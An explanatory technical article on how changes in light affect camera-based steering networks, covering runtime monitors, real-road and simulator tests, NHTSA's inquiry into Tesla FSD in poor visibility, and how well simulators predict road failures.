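Other monitors, such as MarMot, apply metamorphic testing during the drive by running the network on altered copies of the current frame. A slightly brighter copy should hardly change the steering command, and a mirrored copy should reverse it. This checks the steering itself, so unfamiliar light needn't cause an alarm if the network handles it well. Each copy requires another pass through the network, which takes little compute for a network as small as PilotNet.

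However, the monitor will miss a steering error that stays the same when the brightness changes slightly. If the network has lost the lane line, as in the earlier half-brightness example, it may give the same bad command for slightly brighter and darker copies of the image.

Jerky steering could be a simpler warning signal. In Tampuu's tests, drives with jerkier steering tended to have a shorter distance between interventions (a correlation of −0.67), and the team noticed that jerkiness often seemed to precede a takeover. They did not build an alarm from it, and such an alarm would miss a steady drift to one side.

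### What the car does after an alarm

The SelfOracle team assumed in its tests that an alarm would trigger a rescue, but did not build a system to carry it out. The car could slow down, stop or hand control to a human. Braking gently to a stop, at 3 metres per second squared, from the test's top speed of 30 mph (48 km/h) takes about 30 metres and 4.5 seconds, slightly longer than the minimum warning of just over four seconds. A human driver who has been looking elsewhere also needs time to understand the situation.

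The car still has to steer while it brakes. It can't safely rely on the network that set off the alarm, and holding the wheel straight would take it off the road in a bend, so it needs another source of steering that the poor light doesn't affect in the same way. Tampuu's team suggested lidar images as a fallback, although a car that switched to their lidar networks on a snowy road would still have needed a human to intervene every few hundred metres.

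## What happens on real roads when the light changes?

In the Estonian road tests, the weather and the season changed along with the light. In July 2026 Lambertenghi and colleagues avoided this problem by altering the camera images. As their Volkswagen Passat drove along a real street, an onboard program brightened or darkened each image, or added glare, before it reached the DAVE-2-type steering network. They also drove the car in real sun.

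### Editing the images in a moving car

The street is public and 450 metres long, with two-way traffic, a 30 km/h limit, three curves and no lane markings. Parked cars take up part of the right-hand lane, so a car that followed the kerb would hit them. For the drives with edited images, the team used a shorter stretch with two turns and kept the speed at 20 km/h. It ran all these drives in quick succession on one day, which limited how much the real light could change between them.

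Brightening or darkening an image took about 2 milliseconds on the car's computer and adding glare took about 7, well within the 33 milliseconds between images. Five of the 41 edits were too slow to use on the road. One was Poisson noise, so no drive included the extra sensor noise of a real dark scene.

The team first tested each edit at its strongest setting, level 5. If the car completed the route, the team skipped the weaker levels and moved on to the next edit. If the car failed, the team lowered the level one step at a time until a drive succeeded. This took about 70 drives for the 36 usable edits, while testing every level once would have taken 180.

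Skipping weaker edits once the car handles a stronger one works only if stronger edits are always harder for the network, which isn't quite true. On recorded images, an artificial lightning effect changed the steering most at an intermediate level. Because the car completed the route with lightning at level 5, nobody tested it at that intermediate level, which was the most likely to cause trouble.

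### Which changes of light ended a drive

Before the road tests, Lambertenghi's team applied the same edits to 3,840 images of the street, recorded during 128 seconds of driving under cloudy skies. They used the network's output on the unedited images as the reference.

The table converts those results into degrees of steering-wheel rotation. "Typical change" is the square root of the mean squared difference, averaged over the five levels. The last two columns cover only successful drives. Cross-track error is the car's distance in metres from the range of paths it took on three normal drives, and jitter is the average change between consecutive steering commands.

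| Edit | Typical change on recordings | Largest change on one image | Result on the road | Cross-track error | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 65° | 367° | failed at levels 5, 4 and 3; passed at 2 | 0.83 | 8.43 |
| Histogram equalisation | 46° | 170° | passed at level 5 | 1.27 | 13.13 |
| Darker | 43° | 300° | failed at level 5; passed at 4 | 0.84 | 8.24 |
| Lightning | 34° | 213° | passed at level 5 | 0.60 | 10.07 |
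| Brighter | 15° | 128° | passed at level 5 | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Contrast | 13° | 82° | passed at level 5 | 0.67 | 3.80 |

Darkening ended a drive only at level 5. Brightening and the contrast edit never ended one, although the contrast edit had ended almost half of the Donkey Car drives in the 2025 benchmark. Glare is more worrying because the car already failed at level 3, in the middle of the scale. No lighting edit caused a failure at level 1 or 2, so these drives give little support to the claim that small changes in light can make such a network fail.

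The car understeered in all four lighting failures. This would happen if the network's output drifted towards straight ahead, but the team did not investigate the cause. The three failed glare drives each ended about halfway along the route. The team's map of all the failures shows most of the understeer in one area near the middle, so the glare failures probably happened in the same bend. The car might have completed all three drives on a straighter street.

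Each result also comes from a single drive. The team drove once with brightened images, twice with darkened ones and four times with glare. Even a network that fails half its drives could easily pass one, so the successful drive at level 5 is only weak evidence that the network can handle bright images.

The cross-track errors don't show that darkening the images pushed the car off course, because the team published no figure for an unedited drive on the same stretch. In a later experiment, the same network had an average error of 1.18 metres over the whole street with unedited images, more than the 0.84 metres with darkened ones.

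Histogram equalisation, a possible remedy for changes in brightness, produced the highest jitter of all the camera edits. The equalised images differed from the ordinary ones the network was trained on. A network trained on equalised images might drive well, but adding equalisation to an already trained network can make its steering less steady.

### Did the recordings predict the failures?

Steering changes on the recording were a fairly good predictor of which lighting edits would end a drive. Of the six edits in the table, glare and darkening caused the largest single changes, and only those two ended a drive. The chance of picking both at random is 1 in 15.

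Across all the camera edits, the effect on the recording matched failures while driving less closely. Artificial raindrops changed the steering on the recording more than darkening did, but the car completed its drive with them at level 5. JPEG compression changed the steering less than darkening did, but it made the car fail at levels 3, 4 and 5. Unlike in Haq's simulator study, a large effect on a recording did not always mean that the car failed when the network drove.

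Lambertenghi and colleagues ranked the combinations of edit and level by how much each changed the steering on the recording, and again by failure rate on the road. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.56, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.64. When the first ranking used the largest change on a single image instead, the correlation was 0.55.

That interval is narrow for about 70 drives. The team may have counted the untested weaker levels as passes, in which case part of the correlation comes from that assumption.

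The team also compared the five combinations that changed the steering most on the recording with the five that had the highest failure rates on the road, and no combination was on both lists. Ties may explain much of this. Each combination was driven only once, so its failure rate could only be 0% or 100%, and about three dozen combinations tied at 100%. The choice of a top five among them was therefore largely arbitrary. Even if all five combinations from the recording had failed on the road, five chosen at random from 36 failures would include none of them about 45% of the time.

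The correlation of 0.56 is therefore more informative. It suggests that recordings can help decide which edits to test on the road first, but not which ones are safe to skip.

### Three drives in real sun

In the last experiment, the team fine-tuned the network on edited images and tested it in real weather. For each training image, they made one edited copy with a randomly chosen edit and level, then trained on the originals and the copies together. They drove the original and fine-tuned networks alternately along the whole street, three times each in five conditions:

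| Condition | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 completed | 3 of 3 completed |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **The four adverse conditions together** | **1 of 12** | **12 of 12** |

In the sun, all three of the original network's drives ended in collisions, which the team defined as contact with fixed obstacles such as parked cars. Two ended after 13% and 14% of the route, about 60 metres or 11 seconds from the start, which was earlier than any drive in other conditions. The third covered 67% of the route.

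Three failures against three successes look decisive, but six drives prove surprisingly little. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two networks were equally reliable. Three of the six drives succeeded, and there are 20 equally likely ways to distribute three successes among six drives:

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

One of these gives all three successes to the fine-tuned network, and another gives all three to the original. The two-sided probability is therefore

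$$p = \frac{2}{20} = 0.10.$$

Three drives per network could not have produced a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold, whatever the results. With four drives each, an equally clean split would have given 2/70, or about 0.03.

Combining the four adverse conditions gives a much stronger result. Thirteen of the 24 drives succeeded, and all but one of those successes belong to the fine-tuned network:

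$$p = \frac{2\binom{12}{12}\binom{12}{1}}{\binom{24}{13}} = \frac{24}{2{,}496{,}144} \approx 0.00001$$

This calculation treats the drives as independent, which they weren't. Three drives past the same parked cars under the same sun are likely to go wrong in the same way. The opposite extreme is to count each condition as a single result. The fine-tuned network then wins all four, and the probability of either network doing so by chance is 0.125. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between these two figures.

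This is still fairly convincing evidence that the fine-tuned network coped better with bad conditions in general. The evidence about sun glare is much weaker, because only six of the 24 drives took place in it.

The drives also compare only two trained networks, and the team did not test whether training the original for longer on unedited images would have helped too. But unlike in the Udacity simulator, fine-tuning did not make the steering less steady in normal conditions. Average jitter fell from 0.64 to 0.44, though these figures appear to use a different scale from the earlier ones.

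### One street and one car

The team trained and tested the network on the same 450 metres of street. The network may have partly learned where this street bends, which would help it when glare hides the kerb. The same glare could do more harm on an unfamiliar street.

The team reduced this problem by recording the training drives in autumn and testing in winter, when different cars were parked along the road. But the sun is also lower in winter, so the original network may have been tested under a lower sun than in any of its training images. In Munich, where the team works, the noon sun drops from about 42 degrees above the horizon at the start of autumn to about 18 at the start of winter. The team did not publish the sun's height or direction during the tests, so another group could not recreate the same glare.

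All the drives used one car with one type of camera. A camera with better exposure control might have kept more of the road visible, and a worse one might have caused failures in milder glare. The low speed helped because it gave the network more images, and more chances to correct the steering, for every metre of road.

The study by Lambertenghi and colleagues contains no results from night driving. It lists heavy cloud among the real conditions but gives no separate result for it, so darkness appears only in edited images. The Estonian night drives are more direct evidence about real darkness, despite their software fault.

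### Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

The driver-assistance systems in cars on sale are far larger than DAVE-2 and can differ from it in almost every part. The best-documented case involving poor visibility is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only system that drives the car while a human supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving away from radar and introduced software to detect when camera visibility is too poor.

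The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into FSD in October 2024 after four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can come before a recall but is not a finding of a defect. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents.

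NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla's FSD concerns an alleged failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The component at issue is therefore a runtime monitor, a production counterpart of research tools like SelfOracle. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records include more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

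Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's own analysis.

Tesla also said in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation that glare causes at the camera, as NHTSA noted when it closed the first stage of the inquiry. If this means using the sensor's raw values, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing clips, but not detail lost where the sensor itself had saturated. Outsiders can't check the claim, because Tesla asked the agency to keep its presentation on the subject secret (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's web page were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction, according to Land Line's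 *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

The inquiry covers less of the lighting problem than its title suggests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July, defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear". A footnote explains that headlights may clear darkness and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. The definition therefore largely excludes ordinary night driving, and it includes glare only when the camera can't compensate for it.

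In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for figures that would make the crashes much easier to interpret, including how far away FSD can detect objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how often the monitor misses poor visibility or raises a false alarm. NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and about updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility. As in the SelfOracle tests, the makers of a monitor face a trade-off between false alarms and missed failures.

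Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA gave the company more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the engineering analysis as under way.

The crashes are evidence that glare remains a problem on real roads, even for a camera-based system with far more training data than any university's DAVE-2. They are also a reason not to rely on a monitor to catch the problem in time. But NHTSA's documents do not describe the network's design, and the inquiry covers several years of software, so the documents cannot show whether an end-to-end design did better or worse than a modular one would have.

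The failures also differ from those in the Passat tests. When a car hits a vehicle it has not detected, the main fault may be in its braking, even if it steered correctly. A network that outputs only a steering command would not have braked in clear weather either.

Calculating a crash rate from these nine crashes would require knowing how far FSD has driven in glare, fog and dust. That rate would then have to be compared with the rate for human drivers, who also crash when the sun blinds them. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

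Camera recordings from the crashes could help establish the cause. An engineer could reduce the glare in the images, run them through the software version the car was using, and check whether it now detects the vehicle ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the videos, but this test would also require the software.

### Emergency braking in an indoor weather hall

In April 2026, ADAC, the German motoring club, tested cars in an indoor weather hall in Roding, Bavaria, where it could control the conditions. The hall can produce heavy rain, fog and the glare of a low sun. The cars drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary or moving obstacle and had to brake on their own, according to Auto-Medienportal, a German motoring news service.

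None of the cars passed every test. The Mercedes-Benz CLA made the best overall impression and stopped for obstacles even in dense fog, although it once began to brake for a crossing pedestrian and then stopped braking for no apparent reason. The Nio EL6 reacted too little or not at all when visibility in fog dropped below 20 metres, even though it has radar and lidar, which measure distance directly, as well as a camera.

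The camera-only Tesla had no trouble with rain or light fog. In harder conditions it detected the obstacle or warned the driver but did not make an emergency stop. Its record of warnings was somewhat better than that of the cars in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, but the two are hard to compare because ADAC tested emergency braking at low speed in a hall, while the US crashes happened on public roads with FSD in use.

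The BYD Seal had noticeable problems in almost all conditions. In heavy rain and dense fog it hardly reacted, and it did not warn the driver that its systems had stopped working properly.

We can learn very little from these results about the effect of light alone. In the low-sun test that Auto-Medienportal described, a special lamp shone through a wall of fog, so a failure could be due to the glare, the fog or the way fog scatters light. The cars also had to brake rather than steer. A similar hall could still be useful for testing steering networks, because a tester could dim the lamps between drives without changing the road, obstacles or camera.

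## How well do simulator results predict behaviour on the road?

Most of the evidence about how light affects steering networks comes from simulators. Testing how well it predicts behaviour on the road takes paired studies, which run matching tests in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. The Passat drives of 2026 can't show this because they had no simulated counterpart.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of such work, notes that researchers use terms such as "fidelity", "realism" and "validity" inconsistently. The statement that a simulator "predicts the road" can also mean several things.

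### Rates, rankings and individual failures

A simulator can match the road in any of these ways without matching it in the others:

- **The failure rate is the same.** Checking this takes many drives in both places, over the same mix of conditions. The bound from the CARLA experiments requires 738 drives for an error of at most 5 percentage points. On the 450-metre Munich street, that would be about 17 hours of driving at 20 km/h, and the sun would not stay in one place for it.
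- **The order is the same.** The conditions or networks that do worst in simulation also do worst on the road. Checking this takes a range of conditions or networks that clearly differ in difficulty. If they all pass, there is nothing to rank.
- **The same tests fail.** The tester has to run each condition in both places and compare the results pair by pair, because two lists of ten failures may have no entry in common.

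Here is an invented example with 40 lighting conditions:

| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Passes in simulation | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The simulated and road results agree for 30 of the 40 conditions, or 75%, which is no better than predicting a pass every time. Half the simulated failures are false alarms, and the simulator misses 4 of the 10 road failures, even though the overall failure rates are close, at 30% in simulation and 25% on the road.

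Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. If the two sets of results were unrelated, both would show a failure in 0.30 × 0.25 of cases and a pass in 0.70 × 0.75, which adds up to 0.60. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the chance agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.375.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The simulator in this example is still useful for deciding what to test first, because a condition that fails in simulation has a 50% chance of failing on the road, compared with 14% for one that passes. That 14% is too high to justify skipping road tests for the conditions that passed.

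### A small car and its simulated twin

*Mind the Gap!* is the most directly relevant study on lighting, because it altered brightness both in a simulator and on a physical car. The car was a 1:16-scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track. The research team rebuilt the track in the Donkey Car simulator from a photograph and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to those of the real camera.

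The team trained DAVE-2 (in a version with three convolutional and five fully connected layers), Chauffeur and Epoch separately for each world. All six networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. The team then applied 19 image edits at five levels, with one lap for each combination of network, edit and level, or 285 laps in each world.

Over all the edits, the failure rates were almost the same, at 69% in the simulator and 72% on the physical car. For the three edits that changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, they were far apart:

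| Network | Clean laps in the simulator | Clean laps on the physical car | Severity in the simulator | Severity on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 7 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Chauffeur | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| Epoch | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| All three | 18 of 45 | 7 of 45 | – | – |

Severity runs from 0 for a clean lap to 15 for a car that leaves the track for good in the first section. The failure rate for these edits was 60% in the simulator and 84% on the physical car. The overall rates alone do not show this difference.

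The published totals don't show how each lighting lap in the simulator compares with its counterpart on the physical car. But there were 18 clean laps in the simulator and only 7 on the car, so at least 11 of the 18 simulated passes must have failed on the car. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore at most 0.43 for the lighting laps. For all 19 edits together, the counts imply a kappa of about 0.63, which is approximate because the counts differ by a lap or two between the paper's tables.

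The team sorted the edits into five groups, and the ranking of these groups by harm also changed between the simulator and the physical car. For DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, the lighting group was the third most harmful in the simulator but the most harmful on the car. For Epoch, it ranked fourth in both.

Some of the difference may come from the networks, because each world had its own separately trained network. All the lighting changes were made by altering image pixels, so the experiment can't show whether steering under a simulated sunset predicts steering under a real one.

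It does show that a simulator can match the physical car in normal light and still mispredict the effects of lighting changes. In undisturbed driving, the distributions of steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the simulator underestimated how much the lighting edits would harm two of the three networks. A simulator can also overestimate harm. When the team added patterns designed to mislead the networks, Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 laps in the simulator and none on the physical car.

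The team also looked for a way to find the missed failures without repeating every simulator pass on the physical car. Of 86 passes in the simulator, 25 became failures on the physical car. If the team had repeated only the passes in which the network's uncertainty was above the median, it would have found 21 of the 25 failures in 42 physical laps and missed the other four.

### Combining two simulators

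A tester can use two mediocre simulators instead of building a better one, and take a failure seriously only if it happens in both. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Two is Better Than One* with Udacity and BeamNG, a simulator whose cars deform. They generated 10,260 road tests, grouped the roads by number of bends and curvature, and calculated how often each network failed in each group. They then multiplied the two simulators' failure probabilities.

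The table shows how well the results correlated with failures in the Donkey Car simulator, which stood in for the real car. The DAVE-2 in this study had 2.8 million parameters, about eleven times as many as NVIDIA's.

| Network | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Chauffeur | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Epoch | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

On average, the combination scored 0.66, and BeamNG alone scored 0.65. The combination mostly helps testers who don't know which simulator is better, because they avoid relying on the worse one. In one group of roads with three bends, DAVE-2 failed in Udacity but not in BeamNG, so multiplying the two results gave zero. DAVE-2 didn't fail there in the Donkey Car simulator either, so the combination had removed a false alarm from Udacity.

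Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates helps with ranking but distorts the failure rate. If a network fails half its drives in each simulator, the product is 25%, although the rate is 50% in both.

The study varied the shape of the road but not the light, and its reference was the Donkey Car simulator rather than a physical car. This is a serious weakness for light, because that simulator missed many of the physical car's lighting failures in *Mind the Gap!*. Two simulators can also share a flaw. If neither adds sensor noise at dusk, for example, a network may pass in both but fail with a real camera.

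### When every network passes in CARLA

A test that every network passes can't predict which of them will fail on the road. For the Delft master's thesis *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, Buitenweg (2025) trained steering networks in CARLA, then ran them in CARLA, in a much plainer simulator called Gym-Duckietown, and on a small physical robot on a miniature road. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and receiving a score for staying in their lane, rather than by behaviour cloning.

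All eight networks that used colour images completed every lap in CARLA. On the robot, they completed between 0% and 80% of ten trials each. The CARLA scores had no variation, so a correlation with the robot's results was impossible to calculate. The plainer simulator did much better:

| Input image | Networks | Correlation of CARLA with the robot | Correlation of Gym-Duckietown with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
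| Colour | 8 | undefined | 0.80 |
| Greyscale | 8 | −0.01 | 0.41 |
| Each pixel labelled as lane, marking or background | 4 | undefined | 0.89 |

These correlations are fragile. The 0.89 correlation comes from four networks that completed 6, 5, 5 and 5 of their ten trials on the robot, so it depends on a single extra completed trial. Among the colour networks, one did far better than the rest both in the simulator and on the robot, and removing it lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.53.

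The gap in success rates is more convincing. For the colour networks, Gym-Duckietown's success rate was off by 11 percentage points on average and CARLA's by 66. Simpler graphics may not explain Gym-Duckietown's smaller error, because its road closely copied the robot's, while the CARLA test took place in the town where the networks had trained. A test in an unfamiliar CARLA town might have revealed differences between the networks.

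Buitenweg varied the weather in training but not in the tests. The four colour networks trained in changing weather completed an average of 48% of their laps on the robot, compared with 20% for the four trained without it. However, the first four also trained for twice as many steps, so the weather may explain only part of the difference.

### Where the gap comes from

Lambertenghi (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a design that can help to locate the gap as well as measure it. A modular system and an end-to-end one each drove a small vehicle with a camera and LiDAR in four set-ups:

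1. full simulation
2. vehicle-in-the-loop, in which a real vehicle usually carries out the commands while the software receives simulated sensor data
3. mixed reality, which usually adds virtual objects to real sensor data
4. fully real driving

If a network drives well in full simulation but fails when a real vehicle carries out its commands, the likely cause is the vehicle's motion or a delay. If it fails only when it receives real camera images, the simulated images are the more likely cause. The study describes its indoor scenarios by their obstacles, road layouts and surroundings, not by light level. The same four set-ups would suit a lighting test, because a tester can dim the room's lamps.

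Rendering is the most obvious reason simulator results differ from behaviour on the road. In 2020 Bojarski and colleagues listed road texture, glare and colour fringes among the details that can affect a camera-based network and are hard to simulate. Colour fringes appear when a camera captures red, green and blue at slightly different speeds.

A real camera sets its exposure, adds noise and compresses the range of brightness. A simulator may imitate this processing badly or, as CARLA's exposure settings show, in a way that hides the change in lighting.

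Vehicle dynamics can make the road harder or easier than the simulator. Buitenweg noticed that wheel slip and a different turning radius affected the robot. Friction and battery voltage can change the Donkey Car's speed. But a real steering system can smooth out jerky commands. In the Estonian tests by Balesni and colleagues, one network's commands changed at a typical rate of 211 degrees per second, while the angle of the wheels changed at only 46 degrees per second. A simulator that applied every command instantly would make such a network look worse than it is.

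Delay matters because the car keeps moving while the software computes and the wheels turn. The Estonian car's camera took 30 images a second, but its software handled only about 12. At 40 km/h, the car travelled 93 centimetres between decisions instead of 37.

Delay can also worsen an error caused by light. If a shadow has turned a car 5 degrees off course at 25 km/h, and the network responds correctly on the next image, every tenth of a second before the wheels respond still adds 6 centimetres of sideways drift. In a simulator without delay, the same network might recover easily.

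These errors can cancel out in normal conditions. A simulator with images that are too clean and steering that is too jerky may produce about the right failure rate at noon. When the light fades, the missing camera noise matters more while the steering error stays the same, so the simulated failure rate may no longer match the real one.

### A Formula student car trained in simulation

In 2019, Zadok and colleagues used a student racing car to show that a network trained without real-world images can drive a real car. They worked in AirSim, an open-source simulator, and modelled the car's engine, gears and wheels with the engineers who were building it. They checked the model by comparing simulated lap times with the real car's.

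They also matched the camera. For a sensor of width $d$ and a field of view $x$, the required focal length is

$$f = \frac{d}{2\tan(x/2)} = \frac{11.345}{2\tan 30^\circ} \approx 9.8\ \text{mm}.$$

In a laboratory test, researchers placed a 60-degree camera and a 64-degree camera in the same position between rows of traffic cones and turned each to various angles. The network's steering changed more smoothly with the matching camera.

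The team moved outdoors in stages, running the network first on recorded video, then with a stationary camera on a marked track, and finally in the car. The first outdoor images showed that the camera was sensitive to exposure, so the team added software to adjust the exposure automatically.

The largest problem with the car itself was mechanical. The wheels took twice as long to turn as the team had expected, and the car kept leaving the track. The team solved this by slowing the car to 15–20 km/h, whereas the average speed in the simulator was about 25 km/h.

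The car then completed track segments of 100 to 200 metres. This transfer is impressive, but it is only weak evidence that the simulator predicts performance. In simulation, the best network had stayed on the track for three hours, or about 75 kilometres at its average speed. The team did not publish how many drives failed on the real track, so nobody can compare failure rates between the simulator and the track.

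At a certain time of day, when the car drove in some directions, glare disturbed the network's output and often forced the team to abort the drive. The training images had included a moving sun, and about 10% of them had artificial light reflections, but the simulated benchmark could not have revealed this failure because its drives took place at noon.

### Driving through recorded video

NVIDIA avoided the rendering problem by building its simulator from warped recordings of real drives. By 2020 the team called it the Augmented Resimulator.

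For several years, better scores in this simulator went with better driving on the road. Then in mid-2019, the simulated distance between failures kept rising while the real car became less stable. Some recordings mistakenly included lane changes, and networks trained only to stay in their lane copied them perfectly. This revealed that the networks were steering by the distortions in the warped images, which are smallest on the human driver's path.

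Bojarski and colleagues designed a test for this. They recorded the same motorway twice, once with a human driving near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and let the network drive through both recordings. A sound network should take the same path each time. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left|\frac{y_L - \bar{y}}{h_L} + \frac{y_R - \bar{y}}{h_R}\right| \times 100\%.$$

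Here $y_L$ and $y_R$ are the network's average distances from the lane centre in the two recordings, with left as positive, and $\bar{y}$ is their average. The human's distances are $h_L$ and $h_R$. Suppose the human drives 0.4 metres left of centre in the first recording and 0.4 metres right of it in the second, while the network averages 0.3 metres left and 0.1 metres right. Then $\bar{y}$ is 0.1 metres and the score is 50%. Subtracting $\bar{y}$ removes any constant pull to one side, which is a different fault.

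Networks trained on the human driver's path often scored above 50%. After the team switched to training on the lane centre, scores fell below 5% and the cars drove well again. The simulator had ranked networks correctly until the team began choosing networks by their simulator scores. Tuning a network for high scores on simulated darkness carries a similar risk.

### The recording sets the light

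NVIDIA's simulator always shows the lighting of the original drive. Testing at dusk requires either recording a drive at dusk or darkening existing frames, and darkening only changes pixel values. The darkened frames would also keep the simulator's distortions, so a network that uses those distortions to steer could appear to cope with the dark.

Balesni and colleagues compared their road tests with tests in a similar simulator, VISTA. They ran six PilotNet-based networks on the same Estonian track, with three sessions per network on the road and three in VISTA. The correlation between interventions on the road and crashes in VISTA was 0.88 for these six networks and 0.83 for 17 networks from the whole project.

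VISTA ranked the networks well but did not predict well how often they would fail. The six networks needed 56 interventions on the road and had 33 crashes in VISTA. The best one never crashed in VISTA but needed five interventions on the road. The two counts measure slightly different things, because a crash in VISTA meant straying more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, while a safety driver could intervene earlier.

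The correlation also depended on which recording was used. The team used the one that agreed best with the road tests, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. They thought it agreed best because its weather and vegetation were closest to those of the test days. This is consistent with the idea that the light in the recording has to match the light on the road, but the team did not vary light separately from season.

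### Rebuilding a street from its recordings

Newer simulators use recordings to build a three-dimensional model of the street. The survey calls this approach "real2sim", because real-world information shapes the simulation. One common method, Gaussian splatting, builds the scene from a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their position, size and colour until images of the model match the recorded ones. The simulated car can then move further from the recorded path than with warped video.

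The model still inherits the light of the recording, because the program fits the blobs to recorded pixel values, which already include sunlight and shadow. A simple formula shows why this is hard to undo. If $\rho$ is the brightness of a surface in full light and $\ell$ is the share of that light falling on it, the pixel value is roughly

$$x = \rho\,\ell.$$

A value of 80 could be asphalt in full sun (80 × 1) or pale concrete in the shade (200 × 0.4), and a single recording may not contain enough information to tell them apart. Suppose the program mistakes a patch of shaded concrete for asphalt, and a tester then reduces the light to a uniform 0.3 to imitate dusk. On the real street, the shadow would be gone and all the concrete would have a value of 60. In the simulator, the patch would have a value of 24, with a sharp edge around it that a steering network could mistake for the edge of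 the road.

Recordings of the same street at several times of day would make it easier to separate the effect of lighting from that of the road surface, because the surface stays the same while the light changes. Without such recordings, the tester can alter the images with a generative model, as Baresi's team did in the Udacity simulator.

### Does a more realistic image predict better?

The Cam2Sim experiment in Munich gives the clearest evidence that realistic images matter, because DAVE-2 drove the simulated street as reliably as the real one only when the images came from recordings. However, the experiment did not alter the light, and drives that all succeed, both in simulation and on the road, don't show which conditions would make the network fail.

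Biagiola and colleagues also tested realism by training further copies of their networks on simulator images that a generative network had translated to look like photographs of a real track. They applied the same translation during the tests. With the translated images, the two simulators' combined results predicted failures in the Donkey Car simulator less well. The correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.46 for DAVE-2, from 0.70 to 0.42 for Chauffeur and from 0.57 to 0.45 for Epoch.

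This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of realism, because the networks changed along with the images. Those trained on translated images completed 95% of a set of random roads in the Donkey Car simulator, against 69% for the others. Fewer failures leave less variation to predict, which can lower a correlation even if the simulator is just as good. The reference was itself a simulator, so the study can't show whether the translated images were better at predicting how a real car behaves.

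A simulated image needs to match the real one in the details that affect steering, and some of those may be invisible to people. Even an image that looks like a photograph can mislead a network. NVIDIA's networks learned to follow the distortions in such images, and Bojarski's team found that networks could exploit artefacts too subtle for a human to notice.

To test directly how well a simulator predicts the effects of light, a tester could record one street at noon and at dusk, rebuild it in simulation from the noon recording alone, and lower the light in the simulation. Several networks would drive the simulated street, then the real one at dusk. If the simulator results predicted which networks failed on the real street and at which bends, and results from a version with plainer graphics did not, the extra realism would have improved the prediction.
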